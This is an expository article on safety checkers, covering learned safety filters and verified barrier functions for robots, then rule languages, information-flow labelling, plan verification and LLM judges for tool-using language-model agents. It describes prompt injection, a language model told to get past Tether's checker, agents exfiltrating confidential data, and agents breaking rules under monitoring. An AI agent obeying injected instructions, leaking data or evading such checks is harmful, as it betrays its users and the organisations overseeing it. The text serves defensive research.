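A robot with cameras receives images rather than a short list of positions and speeds. A *latent safety filter* therefore works on the latent of a world model, the list of numbers into which the model compresses each image. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes the usual construction. Researchers record the robot succeeding and failing, and train a world model on the recordings to predict how each action changes the latent. They train h on the latents of the labelled images. They then learn V from the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to cause a real failure for every training example. The same training produces a safety policy, a network that outputs the action with the highest V. In use, the filter predicts the latent that would follow a proposed action, and switches to the safety policy if V is too low there.

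The filter can use only the information kept in the latent representation. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that a safe state and an unsafe state can have the same representation, in which case a cautious filter has to refuse both.

The checker also depends on the world model's predictions. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car on normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. With each of three existing filters, the car hit an obstacle. Two of the filters had a built-in alarm for unreliable predictions, and neither alarm went off in time. One alarm compares several predictions of the next latent and treats disagreement as a warning, but all the predictors had learned from normal ground and made the same mistake. The other compares the learned value with its training target,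 but both came from the same faulty model.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the model's prediction for the present moment with what the camera shows. The filter considers a wider range of latents around its next prediction when recent errors are larger, and it judges the action by the lowest V in that range. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

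They also tested the method on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The training data were 350 successful and 150 failed throws. The researchers replayed recorded throws, some under altered conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the camera images reached the world model late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best older filter. This is good evidence that a filter should check its predictions against observations, but it does not make the filter sound, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge. The correction begins only after the model has been wrong, and their theorem limits how often the error exceeds the range considered, not how often the robot fails. The safety policy that takes over also learned in the same world model.

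### One filter for many constraints

A filter trained on toppled vases usually needs new training to handle a new hazard, such as falling wine bottles. Tabbara and colleagues tried to train a single filter that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". They feed the sentence, two camera images and the gripper's position into part of π0.5, an existing policy for robots that follow written instructions. From the policy's internal activity they compute a latent z of 2,048 numbers. Since z depends on the sentence, Q(z, a) can differ for the same scene and action when the constraint changes. The filter accepts an action if Q(z, a) ≥ ε. Otherwise it samples up to 200 alternatives and carries out the acceptable one closest to the original.

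The experiments took place in a simulator, where the arm either moved a block to a goal or wiped dirt off a table. Both tasks took place among a milk box, a wine bottle and a book, and the constraint named one or two of these objects. The controllers that proposed the actions ignored the constraint. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate filter for each object, as well as versions of both kinds of filter that received exact object positions instead of images. Each row of the results table covers 50 scenes per task.

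| Filter | Moving: collisions (%) | Moving: block delivered (%) | Wiping: collisions (%) | Wiping: dirt removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 100 | 84 | 62 |
| Single filter, images | 46 | 40 | 72 | 6 |
| Separate filters, images | 56 | 54 | 58 | 6 |
| Single filter, exact positions | 46 | 60 | 48 | 9 |
| Separate filters, exact positions | 48 | 62 | 18 | 15 |

The single filter prevented some collisions, and in the moving task it did slightly better than the separate ones. But the robot still hit a forbidden object in 46 or 72 per cent of runs, which is not safe by any ordinary standard. By comparison, cars with proved checkers had no crashes in their tests. Using exact positions helped a great deal in the wiping task, so part of the problem was perception. When the arm and a bottle overlap in the picture, the filter can't tell whether they touch or one is behind the other. The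 arm also sometimes avoided one forbidden object and hit another close to it.

In a third task, the arm had to stack coloured blocks in a set order, with the constraint giving one step at a time ("grasp the red cube"). Without the filter, the controller went for the nearest block, which the researchers had deliberately made the wrong one. With the filter working from images, the arm grasped the blocks in the right order in 80 per cent of runs with three blocks and 64 per cent of runs with four.

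A filter that avoided every object would also reduce collisions, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether theirs followed the sentence stating the constraint. They put two objects on the table, named one of them in the constraint, and sent the arm towards each in turn. The filter distinguished between them in the moving task, where the arm touched the named object in 26 per cent of runs and the other in 74 per cent.

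They then repeated the test with objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, such as a moka pot. In the moving task, the arm now touched the named object in 52 per cent of runs and the other object in 60 per cent, so little of the earlier difference remained. In the wiping task, the two figures rose from 38 and 56 per cent to 56 and 70 per cent, which means that the filter intervened less overall. Transfer worked better for the blocks. With new colours, the arm kept the right order in 82 per cent of runs with three blocks, as often as before, though the figure for four blocks fell to 44 per cent. Tabbara and colleagues describe the result as partial transfer, which is fair for the blocks but overstates how well the filter handled new obstacles in the moving task.

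The filter was also too slow for a real robot. Choosing among alternatives took about 220 milliseconds, but the arm needs a new command every 50 milliseconds, so the simulator paused during each choice. Using the safety policy's action directly takes only 43 milliseconds, but this method completed fewer of the three-block stacks when it worked from images.

### Models as labellers

None of these filters learned from labelled pictures. Tabbara and colleagues computed h from the simulator's exact positions by taking the distance between the arm and the named objects and subtracting a small threshold. They had considered using a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to judge whether each picture showed a failure. Such a model could label millions of pictures of spills and toppled stacks, and a person could add a new hazard by describing it in one sentence.

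To test whether current models can do this, they ran π0.5 without a filter in crowded tabletop scenes, with obstacles placed in the robot's way, and recorded 5,000 trajectories. At least one violation occurred in 88.6 per cent of them. They then showed eleven vision-language models 250 images of failures and 250 of harmless moments from these trajectories, using the simulator's contact records as the correct answers.

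The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 75.8 per cent of the pictures correctly. It recognised 95.2 per cent of the harmless pictures but only 56.4 per cent of the failures. GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8 per cent of the failures. Two models classified all 500 pictures as harmless and so scored 50 per cent. Only RoboBrain2.0-32B was heavily biased towards reporting failures. It recognised 85.6 per cent of them but also classified most harmless pictures as failures. Missed failures are the worse error when training a safety checker, because the checker learns to accept the actions that cause them.

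Half of the test pictures showed failures, so the results make the models look better than they would in ordinary use, where failures are rarer. If one moment in a thousand is a failure, the best model would find 56 of the 100 failures in 100,000 pictures and raise about 4,800 false alarms. Training on many pictures can average out random errors, but probably not systematic ones. If a model always misses contacts that happen behind the arm, h will count all of those contacts as safe. These tests cover models available by August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

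In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that needs no labelled failures or separate vision-language model, only a lighter network that finds and tracks the objects in the scene. They found that part of π0.5's attention, the weights it gives to different areas of an image, shows which object the arm is about to approach. The filter exempts that object and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle. If the attention doesn't clearly favour one object, the filter exempts none. In simulated scenes with moving obstacles, it reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76 to 27 per cent, averaged over four groups of tasks. It protects only the gripper, not the rest of the arm.

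This is a clever way to keep up with a changing scene, but part of the filter's specification then comes from the policy it supervises. If π0.5 misreads its instructions and reaches for a wine bottle, the bottle becomes the target and the filter allows the grasp. The filter therefore shares some of the policy's mistakes and loses some of the independence that engineers value in a separate checker.

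Whenever a network supplies h, the specification exists only as the network's weights. Someone who disagrees with a learned h can't point to a wrong number, as an engineer could with a stopping distance that is too short, and can only try examples, add labels and train again. The network also determines what a constraint in plain language covers, even though the constraint looks easier to inspect. Tabbara and colleagues told their filter to have the arm grasp a "cube" of a certain colour when all the candidates were cylinders. In 64 per cent of runs the arm took the cylinders in the order of the colours named. The user may have wanted that, or may have wanted the robot to stop because the instruction made no sense, but nobody had decided which, so the arm's behaviour depended on how the network had been trained.

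### Barrier functions

A learned checker can still come with a proof, if its designers also train a *barrier function* and verify it. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≥ 0 in every state in which the system may start.
- B(s) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(s) ≥ 0, some available action a satisfies (rate of change of B under a) + α(B(s)) ≥ 0.

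Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for instance α(B) = B. The last condition lets B fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 and takes only such actions therefore never reaches a state with B < 0, and all unsafe states have B < 0. The states with B ≥ 0 form an invariant set.

For the car, the margin B = d − v²/2b is a barrier function. Under acceleration a, B changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), which is zero under full braking, so the third condition can always be met. The condition serves as a checker φ(s, a), which accepts a if v(1 + a/b) ≤ B. A car travelling at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s², has B = 25 when it is 50 metres from the edge and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 30 metres B is 5, and the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more.

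For harder systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as B. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states and penalises the network where it breaks one, but the proof requires the conditions to hold at every state.

### Checking a condition over a whole region

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a computer can check infinitely many states at once. The verifier writes the condition as F(s) > 0, where F combines the network B with the equations of motion. It takes a box of states and replaces each curve in F with straight lines that lie just below and just above it over that box. It then passes these lines through the network layer by layer, which is called *bound propagation*, to get a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box. A linear function is lowest at a corner of the box, so its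 minimum is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, either the condition fails somewhere or the lines were too loose. The verifier then uses *branch and bound*, which splits the box and repeats the check on each part, where the lines fit more closely.

A single neuron is enough to see it work. The function ReLU(x), common in neural networks, equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise. Suppose the verifier must show that

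F(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.2

is positive for all x from −1 to 1.

1. ReLU(x) is never below 0, so F(x) is at least −x/2 + 0.2. At x = 1 this bound is −0.3, which settles nothing.
2. The verifier splits the range at 0. From −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is exactly 0 and F(x) = −x/2 + 0.2, which is at least 0.2.
3. From 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x and F(x) = x/2 + 0.2, again at least 0.2.

Both halves pass, so the condition holds on the whole range. A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating its "on" and "off" cases separately. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the process ends when every part has passed or one part yields a counterexample. Designers can add the counterexample to the training data and retrain B. The method has overtaken older ones mainly because graphics processors handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

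### How far the proofs reach

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified barrier functions for six systems with two to four state variables. The third condition involves the slope of B, so they extended bound propagation to cover the network's slope as well as its output. Their largest network had three layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Verifying it took 145 seconds on a desktop computer, while an older kind of solver ran out of time. On one small network that the older solver could verify, it took more than ten minutes and the new method took less than two seconds.

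The number of state variables limits the method more than the size of the network does. Cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and a million for six. One of the six systems needed three million regions and 36 minutes, although its network had only two layers of 64 neurons.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) handled up to 13,659 state variables by considering only systems with a special structure. On a motorway, for example, more cars now never lead to fewer cars later, and if a certain amount of traffic is unsafe, so is any larger amount. The worst case in a box of states is therefore the corner with the most traffic, and one simulator run from that corner can replace runs from every other state in the box. The largest system, a network of oscillators connected like a power grid, took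 13,666 simulator queries and 13 minutes. A motorway with 1,000 sections took nine minutes.

This is a large gain for traffic and power grids, but it does not carry over directly to a robot arm among vases. An arm moving to the right gets closer to a vase, hits it, and would be safe again beyond it, so the unsafe states do not all lie at one end. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can form part of a larger one with the required order, but the motorway and the oscillators already have that order on their own.

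### Checking the certificate during operation

A satellite approaching another one visits very few of its possible states, so most of the work in a complete proof covers states it will never reach. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the barrier function while the system runs. At each step, a monitor computes a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a set time, using only the limits on its thrusters, not the policy. If this region contains an unsafe state, the monitor verifies the barrier function along the part of the function's boundary inside the region. If the check fails, the monitor triggers a fallback.

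The satellite has six state variables. Complete verification took 50 seconds for a barrier function with two layers of eight neurons. For one with eight layers of 16 neurons, it ran for more than two hours without a result. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite acts every 100 milliseconds.

In exchange, the guarantee covers only the period the monitor looks ahead. When Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor from 323 starting points on a barrier function known to be faulty, it raised a warning in 5 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. A warning is useful only if the fallback can still save the system, and near the boundary of the invariant set there may be too little time. The monitor may detect only in flight that the certificate fails, whereas a complete proof shows before launch whether a safe action will always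 exist.

### What the proof takes from the labels

In all these examples, engineers wrote the unsafe set as a formula. Vertovec and colleagues used discs and rectangles, and Alavi and colleagues used a limit on the number of cars. None of these proofs covers a hazard that people had to label. For such a hazard, the unsafe states in the second condition would be those where the learned h is negative, and a learned world model would replace the equations of motion. Li and colleagues' verifier could in principle handle both, since it works on any function built from standard network operations. But a latent of 2,048 numbers is far larger than general methods have handled, and a certificate on the latent does not automatically hold for the real system.

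Even a complete proof of this kind would take h as given. It would show that the system never enters a state that h counts as a failure, but it could not reveal failures that the labels left out. Tabbara and colleagues' stacking task has such a gap, although there the researchers wrote h themselves. It measured only whether the gripper was at the right block. With four blocks, the arm often reached for the correct one and ran into the tower it had already built, which h did not count as a violation. A proof for that filter would have guaranteed the order of the blocks but would not have ruled out collisions with the tower.

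## The deploying organisation writes rules for a software agent

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email, or by running commands on a computer. The agent's request for a bank transfer already specifies the tool, the payee and the amount, so nobody has to train a network to recognise the transfer. The state records what the agent has read and written, and what someone has authorised. The company that deploys the agent or the person who uses it usually writes the checker.

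These agents also read text from strangers. An email or web page may contain instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Training makes it rarer but can't rule it out, so organisations want a check outside the model.

### Why organisations write their own rules

Each organisation that deploys a software agent has to decide what the agent may do, because no law of motion settles this. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that adjusts drug doses by itself. A research laboratory might allow this to speed up its trials, while a hospital might require a person to approve every change. Each organisation therefore needs somewhere to write its decision down.

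Programmers have traditionally scattered such decisions through an application's code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a programmer can easily drop a "not" from a nested condition and so open a file to everyone. An auditor has to read the whole program to find out who can see what, and changing a rule means changing the software. If the rules are in a separate file, in a small language made for the purpose, people can read, audit and change them without touching the rest of the code.

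AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses such a language for its customers' agents and argues that this approach only works at scale if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Engineers make the same argument for proving that a braking rule is correct instead of proving it for the neural network that drives the car.

### Rules on single calls

A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses are to stop, to carry out a fixed action or to have the model reconsider. Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for a simulated household robot, which carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories with the rules in place. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from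 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. However, the checks are ordinary program functions, and nothing proves that the one for family membership gives the right answer.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, block every call that no rule allows. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for instance that messages may go only to Alice. Different tasks need different permissions, so a language model drafts the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, then compares the old and new rules for each tool:

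for all arguments x: if the new rules allow x, the old rules allow x.

If this holds, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise someone has to approve it. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow without approval, even if an injected instruction alters the rules that the model drafts. The organisation, the developer and the user can also set fixed rules, which override the drafted ones.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to prompt injection, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. In that test, however, the researchers set the system to approve every expansion automatically, so the guarantee against expansion did not contribute to the result. The result shows mainly that the model drafted narrow rules.

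Cedar, the language that AWS uses, also refuses any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. Its designers left out general loops, so that software can translate any rule set into formulas for a solver. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), this translation is sound, complete and decidable, which means that the solver can always answer a question about the rules correctly.

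Suppose the rules for a to-do application let every user create lists and see their own, but forbid interns from creating any. Someone combines these into one rule that lets everyone except interns do both. When the solver checks whether the two versions are equivalent, it finds a counterexample, an intern who could see her own lists under the old rules but can't under the new one. Cutler and colleagues report that these checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

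### The same upload, before and after

Cedar gives the same answer to the same request as long as the data about users and files stay the same, but InfoQ (2026) points out that many of the rules organisations want depend on the order of events. For example, an agent may need approval before it acts, or may have to stop contacting outsiders once it has accessed confidential data.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that sends status reports to an outside website. The agent may use the company's confidential inventory for checks but must not send it out.

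1. The agent uploads the report, which is harmless.
2. It copies the inventory into the report file.
3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command.

The checker should accept the first upload and refuse the second. A rule based only on the request has to treat them alike. Schneider's ban on sending after reading would block the second upload, but also every harmless upload that follows.

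In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier tool calls. A Dogwood rule can block the upload of a file if an earlier call copied the inventory into that file. Sistla and colleagues object that such a rule covers only a fixed number of copies. If the data pass through an intermediate file, the organisation needs a second rule, and each kind of copying action needs its own version. With three kinds of action, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five would still get through. By default, Dogwood also checks only calls from the past 24 hours.

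### Labels that travel with the data

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids this by attaching the relevant history to the data. Every file and network address has a label on a scale from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A second scale distinguishes trusted from untrusted data. The agent's working memory, meaning the text in the language model's context, has a label too.

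L(f) is the label of file f, and M is the label of the memory. Tether distinguishes eleven abstract actions, each with a fixed effect on the labels. The main ones are below, leaving out the label of a file's folder, which also counts when the agent copies or downloads something.

| Action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read f | M becomes the higher of M and L(f) |
| Write from memory to f | L(f) becomes the higher of L(f) and M |
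| Copy f to g | L(g) becomes L(f) |
| Combine several files into g | L(g) becomes the highest of their labels |
| Delete f | L(f) returns to the lowest label |
| Upload f | None |

Suppose the rule set allows an upload to an outside site only if L(f) and M are both Public. The report starts as Public, so the checker allows the first upload. Copying the inventory makes the report Sensitive, so the checker blocks the second. Each copy passes on the label, so the number of intermediate copies doesn't matter. The agent can still upload a report copied from a public template.

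Copying doesn't show the data to the language model, so M stays Public. If the agent had opened the inventory, M would have risen to Sensitive and this rule would block all the agent's later uploads to outside sites. The rule is cautious because nobody can tell from outside what a model will do with data it has read.

When the state includes the labels, the checker needs no other history, but it does need a reliable account of what each action does. This is easy to provide for a tool such as "copy file". It is harder for a terminal command, which may start a program that does almost anything, and the text of the command may not show what the program will do.

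Tether finds out what a command does by running it first in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. It records the program's requests to the operating system and holds back network traffic. It then translates these records into abstract actions, and makes the changes permanent only if the rule set permits all of the actions. This is an advantage of working with software, since a car can't try out an action and take it back. Where the records are ambiguous, Tether assumes the worst. For example, it treats a program that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data between them, even if the two were unrelated.

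### A proof for sequences of any length

The rule set in the experiments has 24 rules, plus long lists of paths and exceptions, so it would be easy to make a mistake in it. The properties it is meant to ensure are much shorter to state. One is that Secret data never enter the agent's memory.

Sistla and colleagues write their rule sets in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, so the text that runs as the checker is also the text that the theorem is about. The core of the proof for this property is an induction:

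- *Start.* M is at most Sensitive.
- *Step.* Only two of the eleven actions can raise M, namely reading a file and receiving data from the network. The rule set refuses both if the source is labelled Secret. After a permitted action, M is therefore the higher of two labels that are each at most Sensitive, so it is at most Sensitive as well.

The states in which M is at most Sensitive form an invariant set, and the argument holds however many actions the agent takes. But this argument covers only labels, and a label could in principle be lost as the data moves, so the theorem also covers the data itself. No permitted sequence of actions can bring anything labelled Secret at the start into the agent's memory.

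Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of this kind. One is that sensitive data can reach only local machines and the application's own services. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights once it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. A language model wrote the proofs, but this doesn't make them less reliable, because a small program at the core of Lean checks every step. If a property doesn't hold, the model looks for a counterexample, which is a permitted sequence of actions that ends in a forbidden state.

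All of this begins with abstract actions. On a real computer, the theorems also depend on a trusted base, which Sistla and colleagues list as follows:

- the kernel of the operating system
- the software that traces system calls
- the driver for the disposable file layer
- the network proxy
- the translation from system calls into abstract actions
- Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

The initial labels belong on the list too. If nobody marks the inventory as Sensitive, the agent can upload it even though every theorem still holds. The rule set is small enough to analyse, as Anderson required, but an operating system's kernel is far larger than the one he thought too big.

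The translation is probably the weakest part, because it has to cover every way a program can move data. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated file operations, and then with a language model told to get past the checker in ten tasks. They fixed the gaps they found, and the share of successful attacks fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions. These tests are useful, but they don't prove that the translation has no gaps left.

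### What Tether's figures cover

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). Among the cases they counted as in scope, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs. It also stopped 2.3 per cent of the harmless runs in the first benchmark and 5.0 per cent in the second. Of these 74 false alarms, 50 concerned changes to protected system files that the task had not asked for, which many organisations would want to block.

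"In scope" excludes runs that used background processes or databases, which Tether can block altogether but can't yet follow in detail. It also excludes runs that the researchers could not replay, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, such as a harmful change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2 per cent of the runs in the first benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the second as requiring an understanding of content.

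The perfect score therefore applies to attacks of the kind that Tether was built to model. It is still an achievement, because the harmful runs came from other researchers' benchmarks. The reported false-alarm rates may be somewhat too low, because Sistla and colleagues refined their rules on runs from the same benchmarks. If one run in a thousand is harmful, even the average rate of 4.7 per cent across both benchmarks means about 47 false alarms for every real attack.

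### Verifying a whole plan before it starts

Tether judges each action as it comes, whereas *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write out a plan first and verifies every branch before the agent calls any tool.

Each tool has a *precondition*, which its inputs must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which its result will satisfy. The verifier goes through the plan, updating a *symbolic state*, a formula that describes everything known at that point, whatever values the tools return. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight, which the airline allows within 24 hours of booking. The plan is to look up the booking, calculate its age h in hours, cancel if h ≤ 24 and otherwise decline. After the lookup, the symbolic state contains the lookup's postcondition. On the branch that cancels, it also contains h ≤ 24. The verifier then makes three checks.

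1. *Preconditions.* For every tool call, the symbolic state and the branch condition together must imply the tool's precondition.
2. *Progress.* The plan must not get stuck. If the branches were h < 24 and h > 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have nowhere to go.
3. *Rules about order.* The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path. The airline also requires the agent to check, before any cancellation, that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. This plan has no such check, so the verifier rejects it and tells the agent why.

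Checking the whole plan can enforce some requirements that checking single actions can't. In one benchmark, an agent that has written a file must later read it back to confirm the result. This is a liveness property, but Soteria's plans contain no loops, so every path ends and the verifier can require each one to include the read.

The agent may stray from its plan, so a monitor also checks every call against the rules as the agent works. The monitor aborts the task if a tool returns a result that violates the tool's postcondition. Fulton and Platzer's method instead lifts its restrictions after such a mismatch.

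He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks, and no run broke a rule. None of the alternatives they tried, including AgentSpec, kept more than 93 per cent of runs free of violations in any combination of model and benchmark. Soteria's result is mostly due to its monitor. In 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations and verified plans to 10, and the number fell to zero only with the monitor. A violation here means breaking one of the formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should prevent them all. The verified plans mainly help the agent finish more tasks.

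The rules for each benchmark took a few hours to write. A language model drafted them, and people checked and corrected the drafts. The three sets contain 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The result depends on whether those formulas match what the airline intended and whether the tools behave as their contracts state.

### General rules on existing benchmarks

An organisation might prefer to take over rules that somebody else has written. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a study from October 2026, tested how far general rules can go. They used five, all of the same form. For deletions, the rule is

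always, for every action a: if a is destructive, then someone approved a earlier.

The other rules cover switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded runs against the rules using MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic that also handles data and time limits.

The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8 per cent of the attacks in STAC, a collection of multi-step attacks. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 per cent of attacks but also 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

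The problem lay in the records, not the monitor. A second monitor, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the beginning, so the user has no chance to approve anything later. The rule "payments need approval" therefore flags every payment, and the temporal logic adds nothing. None of the benchmarks recorded the time of each action, so rules such as "approval within the last 24 hours" could not be tested on them. Benchmarks can include approvals. In τ-bench, where simulated customers talk with the agent throughout, 52.5 per cent of runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything.

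A rule can be more precise where the record contains the data it needs. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the payee never appeared in earlier account data. The share of harmless banking runs flagged fell from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across all the models in AgentDojo the new rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs.

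A false-alarm rate of 24 per cent is still too high for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules only to flag runs for a person to review. Tether, which was tested on other benchmarks, had far fewer false alarms with rules that listed which files and addresses mattered in each task. This suggests that the deploying organisation should write such rules, because it knows its payees and which of its files are confidential.

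### A second language model as judge

Many companies instead use a second language model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. This model can consider what the user wanted, and it can detect a harmful change to a program even when the agent was allowed to edit the file. Rules about tool calls do badly on such cases. Kekatos and colleagues also ran their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which the harm often lies in content, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy. The rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones, which is little better than flagging at random.

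Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, the judge in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, on the runs within Tether's scope, using Claude Sonnet 5. With its default instructions, the judge caught 91.6 per cent of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7 per cent of the harmless ones. When the judge was given Tether's rule set to read, it caught 89.2 per cent and stopped 3.5 per cent, fewer false alarms than Tether raised. With the rule set, it missed 2 of 145 attacks in LinuxArena but 35 of 199 in MonitoringBenchHonest.

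The comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage because it leaves out attacks that can be detected only by understanding content. A stronger model would probably also miss fewer attacks. But the judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run, and injected text can mislead a judge just as it can mislead the agent. Adding a judge may also make no difference. In He and colleagues' airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules 11 times without a judge and 11 times with one. There is a proof that Tether's rule set will refuse the next upload of the inventory, but nobody can prove this of a judge, however good its record.

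A system can also combine language models with formal rules, as Progent does with its drafting model and solver. For attacks that lie in the content, Sistla and colleagues suggest using a trained classifier to translate the content into abstract actions, then applying the proved rules to those actions. The guarantee would hold only when the classifier was right, so the trusted base would include a neural network.

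## The public sets the limits and a proof is made against a world model

A company writes rules for its agents mainly to protect itself, its customers and its data. Software that runs a power grid can also harm people who never dealt with the company and had no say in its rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that the limits for such systems should ideally come from collective deliberation, and that developers should have to show that their systems stay within them. The approach has three parts:

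- The *specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and how likely the unacceptable ones may be.
- The *world model* describes what would follow from each output of the AI system.
- The *verifier* proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain a black box. Its outputs go to a *gatekeeper*, which carries out only those that the verifier has approved. A gatekeeper is therefore a safety checker, but its specification can cover effects on society as well as on the machine.

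The public could set limits on accidents instead of judging single actions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention *societal risk curves*, which set how many accidents of each size a society accepts per year. Suppose a country accepts one major blackout per century from an automated grid controller that acts once a minute. The controller takes about 53 million actions in a century, so on average no more than one action in 53 million may cause a major blackout. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a trial on one grid would have to run for three centuries without a major blackout, and the grid would change in the meantime.

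For such low rates, an argument from a model has to replace most testing, as it did in civil engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

### Scales for specifications, proofs and models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would bring if it worked. Most of the checkers from the three earlier approaches fit on this scale.

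| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A policy without a checker |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Users rating a robot's behaviour |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model that judges a coding agent |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The braking rule, Tether's rule set |
| 4 | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | "Always h ≥ 0", with h learned from labels |
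| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Soteria's rules for airline agents |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | A full formal definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | None |

The order does not show how well each kind works now. A learned h ranks above the braking rule because it can express hazards such as spilling a liquid, but the braking rule is far more reliable.

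The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests that are improvised (1), standardised (2) or generated at random from templates (3) |
| 4–5 | Tests that adapt to the system's responses (4) and also to its internal states (5) |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6), starting where failures seem likely (7) |
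| 8 | Such a search, with a known figure for how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. The second motorway network, for example, passed all its test runs before a verification tool found its crashes.

The proved motorway rule, Tether's theorems about abstract actions and the fully verified barrier functions are all at level 9, but the barrier functions reach it only for hazards that engineers had written as formulas. Researchers have test results, at levels 1 to 3, for hazards that people can only recognise on sight and for language models that judge other models. None of these projects combines a comprehensive definition of harm with a proof.

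The scale for world models runs from 0, for no model, to 5. The latent filters use a trained black box, which is level 1. At level 2 the model is also learned, but people can test whether it gives enough weight to established scientific explanations. Level 3 requires experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5 the specification must hold in every possible world, so the verifier needs no model. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-made models at level 4 or 5. That seems high for the motorway equations, which experts can audit but nobody has formally derived from physics.

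### Models that leave room for error

Nobody can predict exactly when a driver will brake or a household will switch on its oven. A safety proof does not need such predictions if the model *over-approximates* the world, meaning that it allows every outcome that could really occur. If all the outcomes the model allows are safe, the real outcome is safe too. Krasowski's survey calls this property conformance and requires it.

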